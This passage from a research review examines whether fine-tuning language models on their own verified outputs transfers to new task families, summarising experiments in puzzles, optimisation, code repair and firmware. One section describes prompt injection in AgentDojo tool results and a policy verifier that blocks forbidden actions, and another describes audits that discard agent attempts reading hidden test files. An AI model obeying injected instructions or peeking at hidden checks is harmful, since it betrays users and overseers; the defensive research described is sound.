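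These experiments show that a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret on its own. A model may improve after RFT because the verifier selected correct outputs, or because the sampling settings and extra training changed its general habits. Separating these two causes requires a control model trained on the same number of unchecked outputs, sampled in the same way. Zhou and colleagues came close to this by matching the number of programs, and found that correctness accounted for essentially all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on verified outputs, and Golubev and colleagues did not train one on unfiltered outputs, so neither experiment measures the effect of filtering.

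### When the outputs come from a teacher

Training on a teacher's attempts can help a model substantially even when the failures are included. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on another model's attempts at the synthetic bug-fixing tasks of *SWE-smith*. The base model solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories raised this to 28.5%, and training on the successes alone raised it to 30.9%. Discarding the failures added 2.4 points to a gain of 21.5.

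Training on 5,000 failures alone also gave 28.5%, averaged over three runs. The student evidently learned a great deal from how the teacher searched, edited and used its tools, whether or not the final patch worked. A model training on its own failures has no outside source of better habits. The comparison below shows how much the effect of filtering can vary.

| Experiment | Whose outputs | Base | No correctness filter | Correctness filter |
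|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, new APPS problems | Own | 20.4% | 20.3% (wrong programs only) | 25.5% |
| *daVinci-Agency*, average of five benchmarks | Own | 40.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% |
| Lee and Liang, 4B model, LiveCodeBench v6 | Own | 37.5% | Below the base | 41.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30B model, LiveCodeBench v6 | Own | 42.4% | 55.3% | Not tested |
| Slinko and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Teacher's | 7.0% | 28.5% | 30.9% |

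### Keeping part of a trajectory

A success filter accepts or rejects a whole trajectory, although a failed attempt can contain many sensible steps and a successful one can contain mistakes. Developers can instead choose which steps to learn from. For a trajectory with actions a₁, a₂ and so on, SFT then maximises

Σ wₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything that happened before action t, and the weight wₜ is 1 for a step the model should learn to produce and 0 for one it should not. A step with zero weight stays in the history. The model can therefore learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. Golubev and colleagues used this method to exclude turns that had caused formatting errors.

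Slinko and colleagues recovered useful material from the teacher's failures. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step in the 5,000 failed trajectories as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it that the attempts had failed. They then gave the harmful steps, about 7% of the total, zero weight in training. Training on these trajectories together with the successes raised the student's score to 32.2%, which is 3.7 points above training on all trajectories unfiltered. Dropping the failures entirely gained 2.4 points over the same baseline.

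Training on selected steps beat ordinary success filtering by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but the model trained this way also had twice as many trajectories. Additional runs trained only on failures give a cleaner comparison. In those runs, masking the harmful steps raised success from 28.5% to 29.7%.

Claude's labels were unreliable. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. This may explain why also masking steps in the successful trajectories reduced the result from 32.2% to 29.4%. Passing the tests is good evidence that a trajectory's steps were acceptable on the whole, so there were probably fewer harmful steps to mask and more good ones that Claude could mask by mistake. However, the comparison uses single training runs, and runs with different random seeds differed by about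 a point on average.

Schröder excluded far more. He trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter student model on verified bug fixes from a 27-billion-parameter teacher. One version learned from every action, the other only from actions that edited or wrote files. Both versions used the same trajectories, training settings and random seed. The test had 46 tasks, each from a different family kept out of training, and each model attempted every task three times.

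| Model | Average tasks solved out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Base | 20.0 |
| Trained on every action | 16.3 |
| Trained only on file edits and writes | 23.0 |

The edits-only model did better than the all-action model on 26 families and worse on 11 (p = 0.010). There is weaker evidence that either kind of training changed performance relative to the base. The edits-only model did better than the base on 18 families and worse on 12 (p = 0.18). The all-action model did worse than the base, but that difference was not statistically significant either. In an earlier development test with six attempts per task, the all-action model and the base solved almost the same number of tasks.

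Other development runs suggest why training only on edits worked better than training on all actions. The base model edited a file in 24 of 46 attempts, and the harness stopped 13 attempts because the model kept repeating itself. The all-action model was similar, with edits in 22 attempts and 10 stopped for repetition. Three edits-only models, trained with different random seeds, each edited a file in 35 to 39 attempts and hit the repetition limit at most twice. Most actions in a bug-fixing trajectory read or search the code, so training on all of them may strengthen the model's tendency to keep exploring instead of making a change. The size of the benefit is uncertain because, with a second training seed, the edits-only model's lead over the all-action model, 23 tasks to 18, was not significant.

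### Limiting easy tasks and repeated training

Another way to refine the training set is to limit how many successes each task contributes. *SWE-smith* found that including many trajectories from tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse. It kept at most three per task, which reduced 6,457 successful trajectories to 5,016, and the resulting 32-billion-parameter student solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The paper gives no score for the same student without the cap, so the cap's contribution is unknown. Zhou and colleagues found that most of a problem's correct programs can be left out with almost no loss in performance, which suggests that a cap does little harm as long as enough examples remain.

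Making more attempts per problem can also help, but only with a strict filter. When Zhou and colleagues increased the attempts from 8 to 32, the model trained on fully correct programs gained another 1.6 points. With a looser filter that accepted half-correct programs, the extra attempts made no measurable difference, and 8 attempts with the strict filter gave a better model than 32 with the looser one.

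Developers can also remove tasks that are too easy. In the second stage of their reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues dropped tasks that the model had solved about two-thirds of the time, along with those it had never solved. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but hardly changed on the newer monthly batches. They also doubled the agent's turn limit and allowed it a longer history, so the rise cannot be attributed to the harder tasks.

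*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar adjustment during training. It compares the current loss on each example (the negative log-probability, averaged over tokens) with the loss before training began. In each batch, it skips the examples whose loss has fallen furthest and trains on the rest. This shifts training from outputs the model has already learned to produce more often to outputs it has barely learned. The filter does not check whether outputs are correct, so a developer would apply it after the success filter.

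The supporting theorem concerns the same ideal target as RFT, the base model's distribution conditioned on success. It applies to a version that stops training on an output once that output's probability has risen by a chosen factor. With the right factor, this version leaves no more of the target badly under-represented than ordinary SFT does, because SFT on a small sample copies the sample's accidental frequencies, while stopping early preserves more of the base model's preferences among correct outputs.

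The experiments, however, used public instruction data, not the model's own outputs. Malladi and colleagues trained OLMo-3 7B, an open model, and compared TailSFT with ordinary SFT on 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. TailSFT gave higher pass@16 in 15 of them, by up to 16.8 points, but pass@1 rose in nine and fell in nine. The benefit was clearer after reinforcement learning, when the TailSFT models had higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, one TailSFT model started slightly behind the ordinary SFT model, at 51.4% against 53.0%, and finished ahead, at 73.5% against 69.6%.

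In expert iteration, the next training set also depends on the model's pass@k, so the model with the best pass@1 after one round may not be the best one to sample from next.

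## Where have gains reached task families left out of training?

A few experiments have found gains on task families left out of training, but in most of them the model also learned from a teacher's outputs or from failed attempts. The clearest gain from training on a model's own successes alone comes from a single run on scientific puzzles, and most of that gain was in one task family.

### Puzzles with trained relatives

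In most of the 27 families of Lorup's *Openhagen Worlds*, a program hides a fact and the model runs a limited number of experiments before answering. In the group testing family, for example, one of many samples is contaminated, and the model can pool any set of samples to learn whether the set contains the bad one. The easiest test level has 32 samples and allows five tests, which is just enough if every test halves the remaining candidates.

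The main test of transfer uses fifteen families that Lorup calls discovery worlds. He trained on twelve and held out three, each of which has close relatives among the twelve:

- In counterfeit coin, the model uses a balance to find the coin of the wrong weight and to tell whether it is heavy or light. The trained relative is group testing. Both reward experiments that split the remaining possibilities evenly, but a balance has three outcomes and a pooled test has two, so a plan for one does not fit the other.
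- In mechanism discrimination, the model decides which of four mechanisms produced its measurements, then predicts a new one. Its relatives ask for a chemical reaction scheme and for the exponents of a power law.
- In automaton learning, the model works out the rules of a hidden machine whose output depends on its internal state as well as its input. Its relatives ask for a hidden rule about triples of numbers and for the bug in a short program.

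On the test puzzles of the three held-out families, a scripted policy that guesses instead of reasoning solved 4.6%, while a scripted solver that tracks every remaining possibility solved 99.5%. The model that Lorup trained, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model already adapted to reason more briefly, solved 8.3% before that training, not far above the guessing policy.

Training had two phases. In the narrow phase, the model practised on the twelve discovery worlds used for training for three rounds of expert iteration, learning only from its own successful episodes. The broad phase continued training the resulting model for four rounds on 23 families, including some outside the discovery worlds. It also used successful episodes from two stronger models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

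| Model | Own episodes used in the phase | Teacher episodes used in the phase | Success on the twelve trained families | Success on the three held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| After the narrow phase | 179 | 0 | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| After the broad phase | 1,699 | 167 | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The narrow phase produced no sign of transfer. The model solved 14 of the 216 held-out puzzles after it, compared with 18 before, a drop that chance could easily produce. Success on group testing, which is closely related to the coin puzzles, rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, but the model solved only 8 of the 72 coin puzzles, compared with 7 before. The model had little practice, though, averaging about fifteen successful episodes per family.

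The whole held-out gain therefore appeared in the broad phase, the one that included teachers. Teachers supplied only 9% of that phase's episodes, and their share fell from a fifth in the first round to about 3% in the last. Even a small share could matter if it covered tasks the model never solved, but the broad phase also used more than nine times as many of the model's own episodes, covered almost twice as many families and had more lenient rules for malformed replies. Lorup ran each phase once, so the experiment cannot separate these influences. Part of the improvement came from the model writing fewer malformed replies.

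### A larger model trained only on its own successes

Lorup trained an adapter for Qwen3.8-27B for two rounds on the model's own successful episodes, without a teacher or a narrow phase. Success on the three held-out families rose from 39.4% to 51.4%. The table compares this run with the smaller model's run, which included teacher episodes in its broad phase.

| Held-out family (72 puzzles each) | 9B: start | 9B: after narrow | 9B: after broad | 27B: before | 27B: after |
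|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit coin | 7 | 8 | 18 | 24 | 46 |
| Mechanism discrimination | 11 | 6 | 18 | 47 | 51 |
| Automaton learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| All three | 18 | 14 | 36 | 85 | 111 |

Of the 27B model's 26 additional successes, 22 were on counterfeit coin puzzles. Better formatting cannot explain these 22, because even before training, malformed replies had never ended one of the model's coin puzzles. Neither model improved at automaton learning. The 9B model had solved none of those puzzles before training, but the 27B model had already solved about a fifth.

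On the twelve trained families, the 27B model gained only 1.9 points (95% interval −1.3 to 5.2), less than it gained on the families left out of training. Averaging explains part of the difference. Solving 22 more coin puzzles raises an average over three families by 10 points, but the same improvement in one of the twelve trained families would raise their average by less than 3. Some trained families also had little room to improve. For example, the 27B model solved all 72 group-testing puzzles before training.

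That perfect score makes it harder to attribute the gain on coins to group testing. If nearly all of the model's group-testing attempts also passed during practice, the success filter removed almost none of them, so practice on that family should have changed the model little at first. The gain may have come from practice on other families, or from a general change in how the model works through a puzzle. Lorup did not train a comparison model on unfiltered episodes, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from selecting successes.

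### Why the held-out gains remain uncertain

One of Lorup's two uncertainty estimates resamples individual puzzles, which gives the 27B model's 12-point gain on the three held-out families a 95% interval from 4.6 to 19.4 points. This interval treats the families as fixed, so it estimates how much the gain would vary with other puzzles from the same families. It doesn't measure whether other families would improve too.

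To address that, Lorup resampled whole families, drawing three at random from the three available, allowing repeats, and averaging their gains. This widened the interval to between 0 and 30.6 points.

The lower end is zero because there are only three families. Three draws can come out in 27 equally likely ways, and in one of them all three are automaton learning, which did not change, so the average gain is zero. That outcome has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The upper end is the gain on counterfeit coin for the same reason. With three families, this kind of interval always runs from the worst family's result to the best one's, however many puzzles each family contains.

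The 9B model gained 8.3 points, with an interval from 0 to 15.3. The lower end is 0, again because automaton learning stayed at zero. If one more held-out family had improved, the lower end would have been above zero, since the chance of drawing automaton learning all four times is only 1 in 256.

The results are therefore good evidence that both models became better at weighing coins. The evidence for mechanism discrimination is weaker, since the 27B model solved only four more of those puzzles and the interval for the 9B model's gain over its starting point includes zero. Neither run can show how often training would help on a new task family.

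Lorup also held out a family about faults in pipe networks, from a separate group of physics puzzles. The 9B model solved one of the family's 96 test puzzles at the start and none after the broad phase. The trained physics families did not improve either, so the result is weak evidence about transfer.

### Optimisation tasks learned from a teacher

In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on many more tasks. They assembled 371 optimisation tasks, including packing circles into a square, speeding up numerical routines and fitting formulas to data. These tasks have no single correct answer, but a program can score any solution. They trained models on 355 of the tasks and reported an average gain of 10.22% across 22 held-out tasks.

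A model works on these tasks through OpenEvolve, a harness that runs an evolutionary search. At each step, the harness shows the model an existing solution and some earlier attempts with their scores, and prompts it for a new solution. The harness then scores the new solution and stores it for later steps. Lee and colleagues gave each model 100 steps per task and counted only its best score.

Lee and colleagues distilled a 397-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, into four Qwen students with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They ran the search with the teacher, which produced all the training examples, and counted a step as successful if it scored better than the previous solution. They kept only the successful steps and used SFT to train each student to produce the teacher's next solution.

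Training only on steps that improved the score seems to matter. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on 30,445 such steps beat its base on all three mathematical problems in one comparison. When the training data also included steps that left the score unchanged or made it worse, the student did worse than its base on all three. Some of the gain may come from the teacher's own methods. For instance, the 9-billion-parameter student rewrote a convolution routine using JAX, a numerical computing library. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the many training examples that used JAX, all of which the teacher wrote.

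### What the ten per cent measures

The 10.22% is an average change in score relative to the base model, not a rise in the share of tasks solved. It closely matches the largest student's average gain of 10.24% over ten tasks in mathematics, algorithm engineering and system performance, and does not describe all the students or all 22 tasks. The other students gained much less. Lee and colleagues report the six competitive-programming tasks separately, with scores from 0 to 100.

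| Student | Average relative gain, ten tasks | Largest gain on one of them | Average programming score, base | Average programming score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.56% | Circle packing, 22.5% | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| 4B | 3.40% | Transaction (system performance), 74.3% | 14.5 | 32.0 |
| 8B | 3.17% | Hadamard determinant, 10.9% | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| 9B | 10.24% | Circle packing, 65.1% | 32.5 | 46.0 |

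Most of the 9B student's average gain comes from circle packing, where its score rose 65%, from 1.17 to 1.94. Without that task, the average gain would be about 4%. The median gain over all ten tasks was about 2%. The 9B base model had done unusually badly at circle packing, since even the smaller 4B base scored 1.68. Much of the 65% may therefore reflect one poor search by the 9B base model.

Small differences are also hard to interpret. On the Transaction task, the 4B base model's best score was 3% below the starting program's, even though a search can always return the program it started from. Scores on this task evidently vary between measurements, so a gain of a few per cent could be noise.

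The competitive-programming results are stronger evidence that the training helped. Two students gained 13 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, and the 2B student, which had scored zero on all six problems, scored above zero on five. But the 8B student barely improved, and its score rose on only one problem. The collection contains 172 other competitive-programming problems, so these six were new problems in a domain the students had practised.

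### How far the optimisation tasks were from training

Some of the other held-out tasks were closely related to others in the collection. The tests included the first and second of a set of related mathematical inequalities, and the collection also contains the third. The tests included two-dimensional convolution, and the collection contains the one-dimensional version. One test was to find a polygon that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible, and the collection also contains a competitive-programming version of that problem. Lee and colleagues excluded only 16 of the collection's tasks from training, so most of these related tasks must have been used for training, although they do not identify the excluded tasks.

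A close relative did not guarantee a large gain. On the fishing problem, the students' scores changed by between −0.2% and 1.8%.

The four system-performance tasks were probably the least like the training tasks, because none of the collection's ten groups covers that domain. Across the four students and four tasks, 15 of the 16 scores improved, though five of the improvements were below 0.5%. This is some evidence that the training helped outside the practised domains. But Lee and colleagues used OpenEvolve both to collect the examples and to run the tests, so the students may only have become better at working within that search. They acknowledge that the gains may not carry over to a different harness.

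Scores on three held-out tasks also tended to rise as the number of training tasks increased from 15 to 355, with an average improvement of 14.1%. One of the three was circle packing, so the gains behind this average may be as uneven as those behind the main one.

### Following rules in an unfamiliar set of tasks

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to follow a written policy, using the model's own attempts in AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks with tools such as email and bank transfers. Text planted in the tools' results is meant to divert the agent to some other action, an attack known as prompt injection. The verifier, a program compiled from the policy, checks every tool call and can, for example, reject an email to someone the user never named.

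Yu trained the agent on banking and travel tasks, then tested it on office tasks, which had their own policy. The share of attempts with a policy violation fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for an agent that had also practised office tasks. The share of tasks completed rose from 34.8% to 42.9%.

RFT accounted for only a third of this improvement. Yu first fine-tuned an adapter on the agent's own attempts that completed the task and obeyed the policy, which reduced violations to 28.8%. A second stage of preference training then reduced them to 16.7% by teaching the agent to favour those attempts over its own violating ones, which were cut off at the forbidden call.

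The six-point reduction from RFT may be unreliable. When Yu included office tasks in the fine-tuning, violations on the held-out office tasks stayed at 34.8%. It would be surprising if training on less relevant tasks really worked better, and the comparison uses only one training run of each kind.

The improvement was mostly on tools that also appeared in the travel suite. The share of attempts with a forbidden calendar entry fell from 22.6% to 8.3%, and the share with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero. Among tools found only in the office suite, forbidden email deletions fell from 2.6% to zero, but forbidden file deletions rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The office policy also shared two kinds of check with the travel policy, including whether the user had named the target of an action. Yu therefore claims measurable transfer but not a general understanding of policies.

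Some of the reduction in violations may come from the agent avoiding the tools altogether rather than learning which uses the policy allows. In the version trained on all three suites, permitted calendar entries in the office tasks fell from 3.2 per 100 attempts to none.

### What the positive cases share

All of these gains came on tasks that differed from the training tasks in what the model had to work out, but not in how it interacted with them. Lorup's models still ran experiments and then committed to an answer, Lee and colleagues' students worked inside the same search, and Yu's agent called tools in the same format. None of the experiments tested whether the gains would hold with a different harness.

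Most of the improved tasks also shared something more specific with the training tasks, such as a way of narrowing down possibilities, a type of programming problem or the same email tool. The main exception is the system-performance tasks, where the training examples came from a much stronger model.

When a model learned only from its own successes, the gains on held-out families came from tasks it could already solve some of the time. Before training, Lorup's two models solved 7 and 24 of the 72 coin puzzles, and Yu's agent completed about a third of its office tasks. The 2B student that at first solved none of the programming problems improved only after training on a teacher's solutions.

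## What happened on code repair, firmware and mechanical design?

Schröder ran four experiments on programming and engineering tasks, and none showed a reliable gain on held-out task families. Only two trained a model solely on its own successes.

| Model | Outputs used in training | Training method | Result on held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | Its own successful repairs | SFT | 7 of 23 tasks, against 9 for the base |
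| 8B | The 27B model's successful repairs | SFT (teacher distillation) | 23.0 of 46 tasks, against 20.0 for the base |
| 27B, two generations | Its own attempts, including failures | Reinforcement learning and self-distillation | No measured gain over the base |
| 4B | Its own correct reasoning about Lua programs | Imitation, three rounds | 44.8%, against 41.0% at the start |

Mechanical design has no held-out result. The 27B model practised it in the third experiment, but the test would have taken too long to finish.

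### Seeded faults and hidden tests

Each repair task is to fix a fault that a program seeds in one of eight small repositories, five in Python and three in Lua, each with 250 to 296 tests. Before seeding faults, the program runs the tests twice on a clean copy and stops if any fail. Afterwards it drops near-duplicates and faults that stop the code from building or cause no test to fail, which leaves 1,244 tasks.

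The model works without the failing tests. Once it has finished, a separate verifier puts them back and runs both the tests that the fault broke and the tests that should still pass. For example, a patch that makes `parser.py` return the right value for one input and breaks it for every other could pass the first group but would fail the second. The verifier also rejects any patch that changes a protected file.

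An audit then discards any attempt in which the model named a path outside its working copy or printed text from the hidden files. In the 27B model's first pass over 370 practice tasks, 152 patches passed the hidden tests, and the audit discarded 52 of them. Even a harmless mention of an outside path fails the audit, so the audit probably removed some legitimate repairs from the training data.

Schröder reserved 46 files, each counting as one family, for the final test. The practice tasks came from other files in the same eight repositories. The first two experiments therefore tested transfer to new files in familiar repositories, which should be easier than transfer to a new repository. Undoing a small artificial fault may also differ from diagnosing a bug a developer introduced by accident.

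### A 27B model trained on its own repairs

The first experiment is the most direct test of RFT on code repair. The 27B model trained for one pass on 113 of its own verified trajectories, then made one attempt at each of 23 tasks from different held-out families.

Schröder also trained a control model on the same 113 trajectories, but with the task instructions shuffled among them, so a successful repair to a calendar function might follow a description of a fault in a Markdown renderer. The control could still learn what a successful attempt looks like, including its commands, length and ending, but it had much less opportunity to learn how to get from a symptom to a particular repair.

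| Model | Tasks solved out of 23 | Families won and lost against the base | Median steps per attempt | Total tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | – | 32 | 782 |
| Trained on its own repairs | 7 | 3 won, 4 lost | 13 | 474 |
| Trained with shuffled instructions | 7 | 2 won, 6 lost | 12 | 392 |
| Trained on its own repairs, one record per action | 6 | 1 won, 4 lost | 16 | 632 |

Training cut the model's median attempt from 32 steps to 13. The drop was just as large when the instructions did not match the repairs, so it did not depend on learning which repair suits which symptom. It probably came from the choice of training examples. Schröder removed trajectories longer than 16,384 tokens, the most the trainer could take, which excluded 130 of the 262 successful attempts on the practice tasks. The model therefore trained only on the shorter half of its successes and may have learned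 to stop early.

The control is less informative about repair skill. Both trained models solved seven tasks, but with so few tasks an equal score could hide a real difference. The comparison with the base is just as weak. The audit and harness failures left only 13 families in which both models had a usable attempt, and six of those were ties. Schröder used a one-sided sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least as many wins. The trained model had to win all seven remaining families to reach the 5% threshold. Even with an 80% chance of winning each one, it would win all seven only 21% of the time. Two runs of the unchanged base also differed from each other by about as much as the trained model differed from the base.

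The null result is therefore compatible with a moderate gain or a moderate loss. A fault in loading the adapter is unlikely to explain the result, because the model served for the test closely matched the trained model. When Schröder split the trajectories into 2,490 single-action records and trained for 1,200 steps instead of 57, the model solved six tasks.

A small training set can still produce a large gain. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on only 24 of its own verified plans for rearranging blocks. The model wrote the plans with its reasoning mode on and learned to produce them with it off. Success on new puzzles of the same kind rose from 1 of 80 to 57 of 80, and all eight repetitions with new training seeds also showed large gains. But the base model could already solve 30 of the 80 puzzles with reasoning on, so training mainly made an existing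 ability available with reasoning off. The test puzzles also had the same number of blocks as the training puzzles. In separate experiments on workflow tasks, Salas found that transfer was selective. Repairing unfamiliar source files requires a less uniform skill than rearranging blocks, and 113 short examples may be too few to teach it.

### An 8B student trained on the 27B model's repairs

The second experiment used a teacher because the 8B model, Qwen3-8B, almost never edited a file in an early pilot and so produced too few successes to learn from. A first student, trained on 114 records from the 27B model, solved none of the 21 tasks on which it could be compared with its base model, which solved one. Schröder then changed how the agent ran, enlarged the training set to 769 records and trained only on file edits and writes, which had worked better than training on every action.

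This student scored 23.0 out of 46 on the held-out tasks, and its base scored 20.0. The student did better than the base on 18 families, worse on 12 and the same on 16 (p = 0.18). It needed 20 wins among the 30 untied families to pass the sign test, so it fell two short.

This test had much more power than the 23-task pilot, but only for large effects. If the student's true chance of winning each untied family were 80%, the test would detect the gain 97% of the time. This drops to 73% if the chance were 70%, and to 29% if it were 60%, the share the student actually won. The 95% interval for the change in success runs from a loss of 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 18.8. The experiment is therefore some evidence against a large, consistent benefit, but it does not rule out a small one.

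Even the student's three-task lead may not reflect better repairs, because the audit flagged 35 of the base's 138 attempts but only 10 of the student's, and the averages appear to count flagged attempts as failures. Among the remaining attempts, the base solved 60 of 103 (58%) and the student 69 of 128 (54%). However, the flagged attempts may have been on harder tasks, in which case these percentages make the base look better than it is.

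### Two generations on code and firmware

In the third experiment, Qwen3.8-27B learned from its own attempts without a stronger teacher, but the training was not SFT on successes. Schröder gave it three kinds of task at first:

- repairing seeded faults in repositories, including tests with several faults at once;
- fixing small firmware programs for microcontroller boards, which the verifier ran in an emulator against hidden checks;
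- turning a drawing of a mechanical part into a solid that could be manufactured, which the verifier compared with a reference shape.

One version used reinforcement learning. The plan called for four attempts at each repository task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then weighted each attempt by its reward minus the average for that task, divided by the standard deviation. If one attempt out of four succeeds, it gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero and the task contributes nothing to training.

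A second version also used self-distillation to train on tasks where every attempt had failed. A copy of the base model received the failing checks and, where one existed, the correct change. Training then raised the probability of tokens in the failed attempt to which this copy gave a higher probability than the model had when writing them, and lowered the probability of the rest. This lets the model learn from tasks that a success filter would discard, but the method requires information that isn't available when the model attempts a task.

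The self-distillation version won more held-out tasks than it lost and replaced the base as the starting point for the next generation. The version with reinforcement learning alone improved on repository faults but got worse on firmware. The second generation focused on practice tasks the model had not always solved and on new tasks containing several faults. It produced another small gain, which was not statistically significant.

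These gains disappeared when the base model was retested under the same conditions as the trained models, leaving neither generation with a gain over it. The first generation's original baseline came from an older version of the serving software, which had cut off some of the base model's attempts. Running about a hundred agents on one graphics card had also slowed the model so much that time limits ended some correct attempts.

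The base model solved about nine in ten of these held-out tasks, so correcting half of its failures would raise the score by only about five percentage points. The practice tasks were also too easy in the first generation, because the model solved most single-fault tasks on every attempt and learned nothing from them. This null result is therefore weak evidence about what the same training could do on harder tasks.

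The second-generation model used about a tenth fewer tokens per solved task than the base model on every kind of task tested. Schröder noticed this after examining several outcomes, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. As with the earlier 27B model, training seems to have shortened the work without raising the success rate.

### Verified reasoning about Lua programs

The fourth experiment used a simpler task, predicting what a short Lua program prints. Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, the Lua interpreter checked the answer, and the model was then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After three rounds, pass@1 on six families absent from training had risen from 41.0% to 44.8%.

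The run finished higher on the unseen families than it started, but it did not show the steady rise that Schröder had required. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Two other runs, which used reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, started at 44.1% and 44.2% on unseen families. If all three runs began from the same base model and used the same test, that model's score varied by 3.2 points, almost as much as the 3.8-point gain.

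The model trained on its own reasoning correctly answered 21 of the 889 programs in a separate exam, which were chosen because the base model had failed each of them in all four attempts. Models trained on the interpreter's answers to their own programs, including programs they had predicted wrongly, correctly answered between 59 and 83. Training on its own reasoning therefore helped the model on the exam, but only slightly.

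### Earlier self-training on repositories

Training a model on its own repairs had given weak results before. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 2,438 practice tasks from GitHub issues in 11 Python repositories. None of these repositories appears in SWE-bench, the benchmark they used for testing.

Pan and colleagues first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, rose from 3.0% to 15.3%. The fine-tuned model then attempted each practice task six times and produced 868 successful trajectories. When they trained the original Qwen model on both sets of trajectories, it reached only 8.7%, less than half the gain it had made from the first set alone.

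The cause is unclear. The student's successes made up 64% of the combined data, and repeated successes on easy tasks may have taken up much of that data. Pan and colleagues suggested that a stronger base model or a more advanced reinforcement-learning method might do better.

Results were somewhat better with MoatlessTools, a harness that guides the model through fixed stages. Two models made 30 attempts per round at each of 230 easier practice tasks and trained on their own successes, with no teacher. Results were best when training used at most two successes per task, with priority given to those with fewer steps.

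| Round | 7B: issues solved | 7B: attempts with no edit | 32B: issues solved | 32B: attempts with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.0% | 56.3% | 19.0% | 24.3% |
| First | 9.0% | 29.0% | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| Second | 10.0% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 9.7% |

After training, the 32B model left the code unedited in about 44 fewer of the 300 attempts but solved only two more issues, so almost none of its additional edits were correct. The 7B model solved nine more issues, perhaps because failing to edit had been a larger obstacle for it. These results resemble Schröder's, in which training changed how long the models worked more than how well they repaired code.

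The amount of data may also matter. A round with two successes per task can supply at most 460 trajectories. Golubev and colleagues used over 14 times as many to get their nine-point gain, and part of that gain probably came from better formatting.

### Hardware code, CAD and other engineering tasks

Studies from 2026 on other engineering tasks do little to settle whether RFT transfers, because they use different training methods or test on tasks close to the practised ones. The strongest gains are in hardware design. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, not RFT, to train Qwen3.8-27B to write register-transfer-level code, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle.

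The model began with 60 practice tasks, then searched public software for material related to its weaknesses and built 100 more. Its success rate on 60 reserved tasks rose from 55.0% to 75.0%. A control trained for the same number of updates on only the original 60 tasks reached 58.3%, so the wider range of tasks accounted for ten of the twelve additional tasks solved. The reserved tasks came from a collection covering the same seven application areas as the researchers' main training set, which makes this mostly evidence about new tasks of a familiar kind.

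Results on separate benchmarks are more relevant to transfer. The success rate rose from 81.7% to 93.0% on CVDP, a collection of Verilog design problems, and from 90.0% to 96.0% on RTLLM, another such collection. Wu and colleagues ran all these benchmarks in the same development environment, so some of the gain may come from better use of that environment's tools.

*MusaCoder* (2026) describes training a model to translate PyTorch code into GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. RFT is the second of three stages. It follows ordinary SFT and prepares the model for reinforcement learning by fitting it more closely to this known task. The final model's performance therefore also depends on the other two stages.

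*GIFT* (Giannone, Doris and colleagues, 2026), a study in computer-aided design, is a closer parallel to RFT. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model that takes an image of a part and writes a program to build it. A geometry program scored each resulting solid against the correct one by dividing the volume they shared by the total volume they covered. Giannone and colleagues kept the model's programs that scored from 0.9 up to 0.99 as alternative correct answers. They also turned near misses, which scored from 0.5 up to 0.9, into new training images and paired those with the original correct programs.

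The model's average score was 12% higher than that of a model trained only on the original examples. The model learned from its own successes and, through the near misses, from the reference programs, so the method goes beyond RFT. The result shows that training on checked outputs can improve mechanical design when the practice and test parts come from the same dataset, but it does not answer the question left open by Schröder's unfinished test.

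*A Self-Evolving Agentic Framework for Metasurface Inverse Design* (2026) has a better design for testing transfer. It covers metasurfaces, thin patterned surfaces that control light, and describes training on one group of task families and testing on another, then swapping the groups. This helps distinguish transfer from a test group that happens to be easy. In one direction, however, the tasks used to guide development belonged to the same class of device as the test tasks. The method also improved written instructions for the model rather than fine-tuning its weights, so the results do not measure RFT.

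## Why can the gains stop at the training distribution?

Some evidence supports each of five explanations, and several may apply to the same model. Tasks that the model never solves supply no training examples. The model may learn the format of the practice tasks more than the skill behind them. The success filter may keep lucky guesses and shortcuts. Training may make the model commit to an answer too quickly, or training may end before a wider improvement appears. Most of the evidence on hasty answers and short training comes from mathematics, and much of it comes from methods other than RFT.

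### Unsolved tasks supply no examples

If the model always fails the only tasks that would teach a skill, it gets no training examples of that skill and can't improve on held-out task families that need it.

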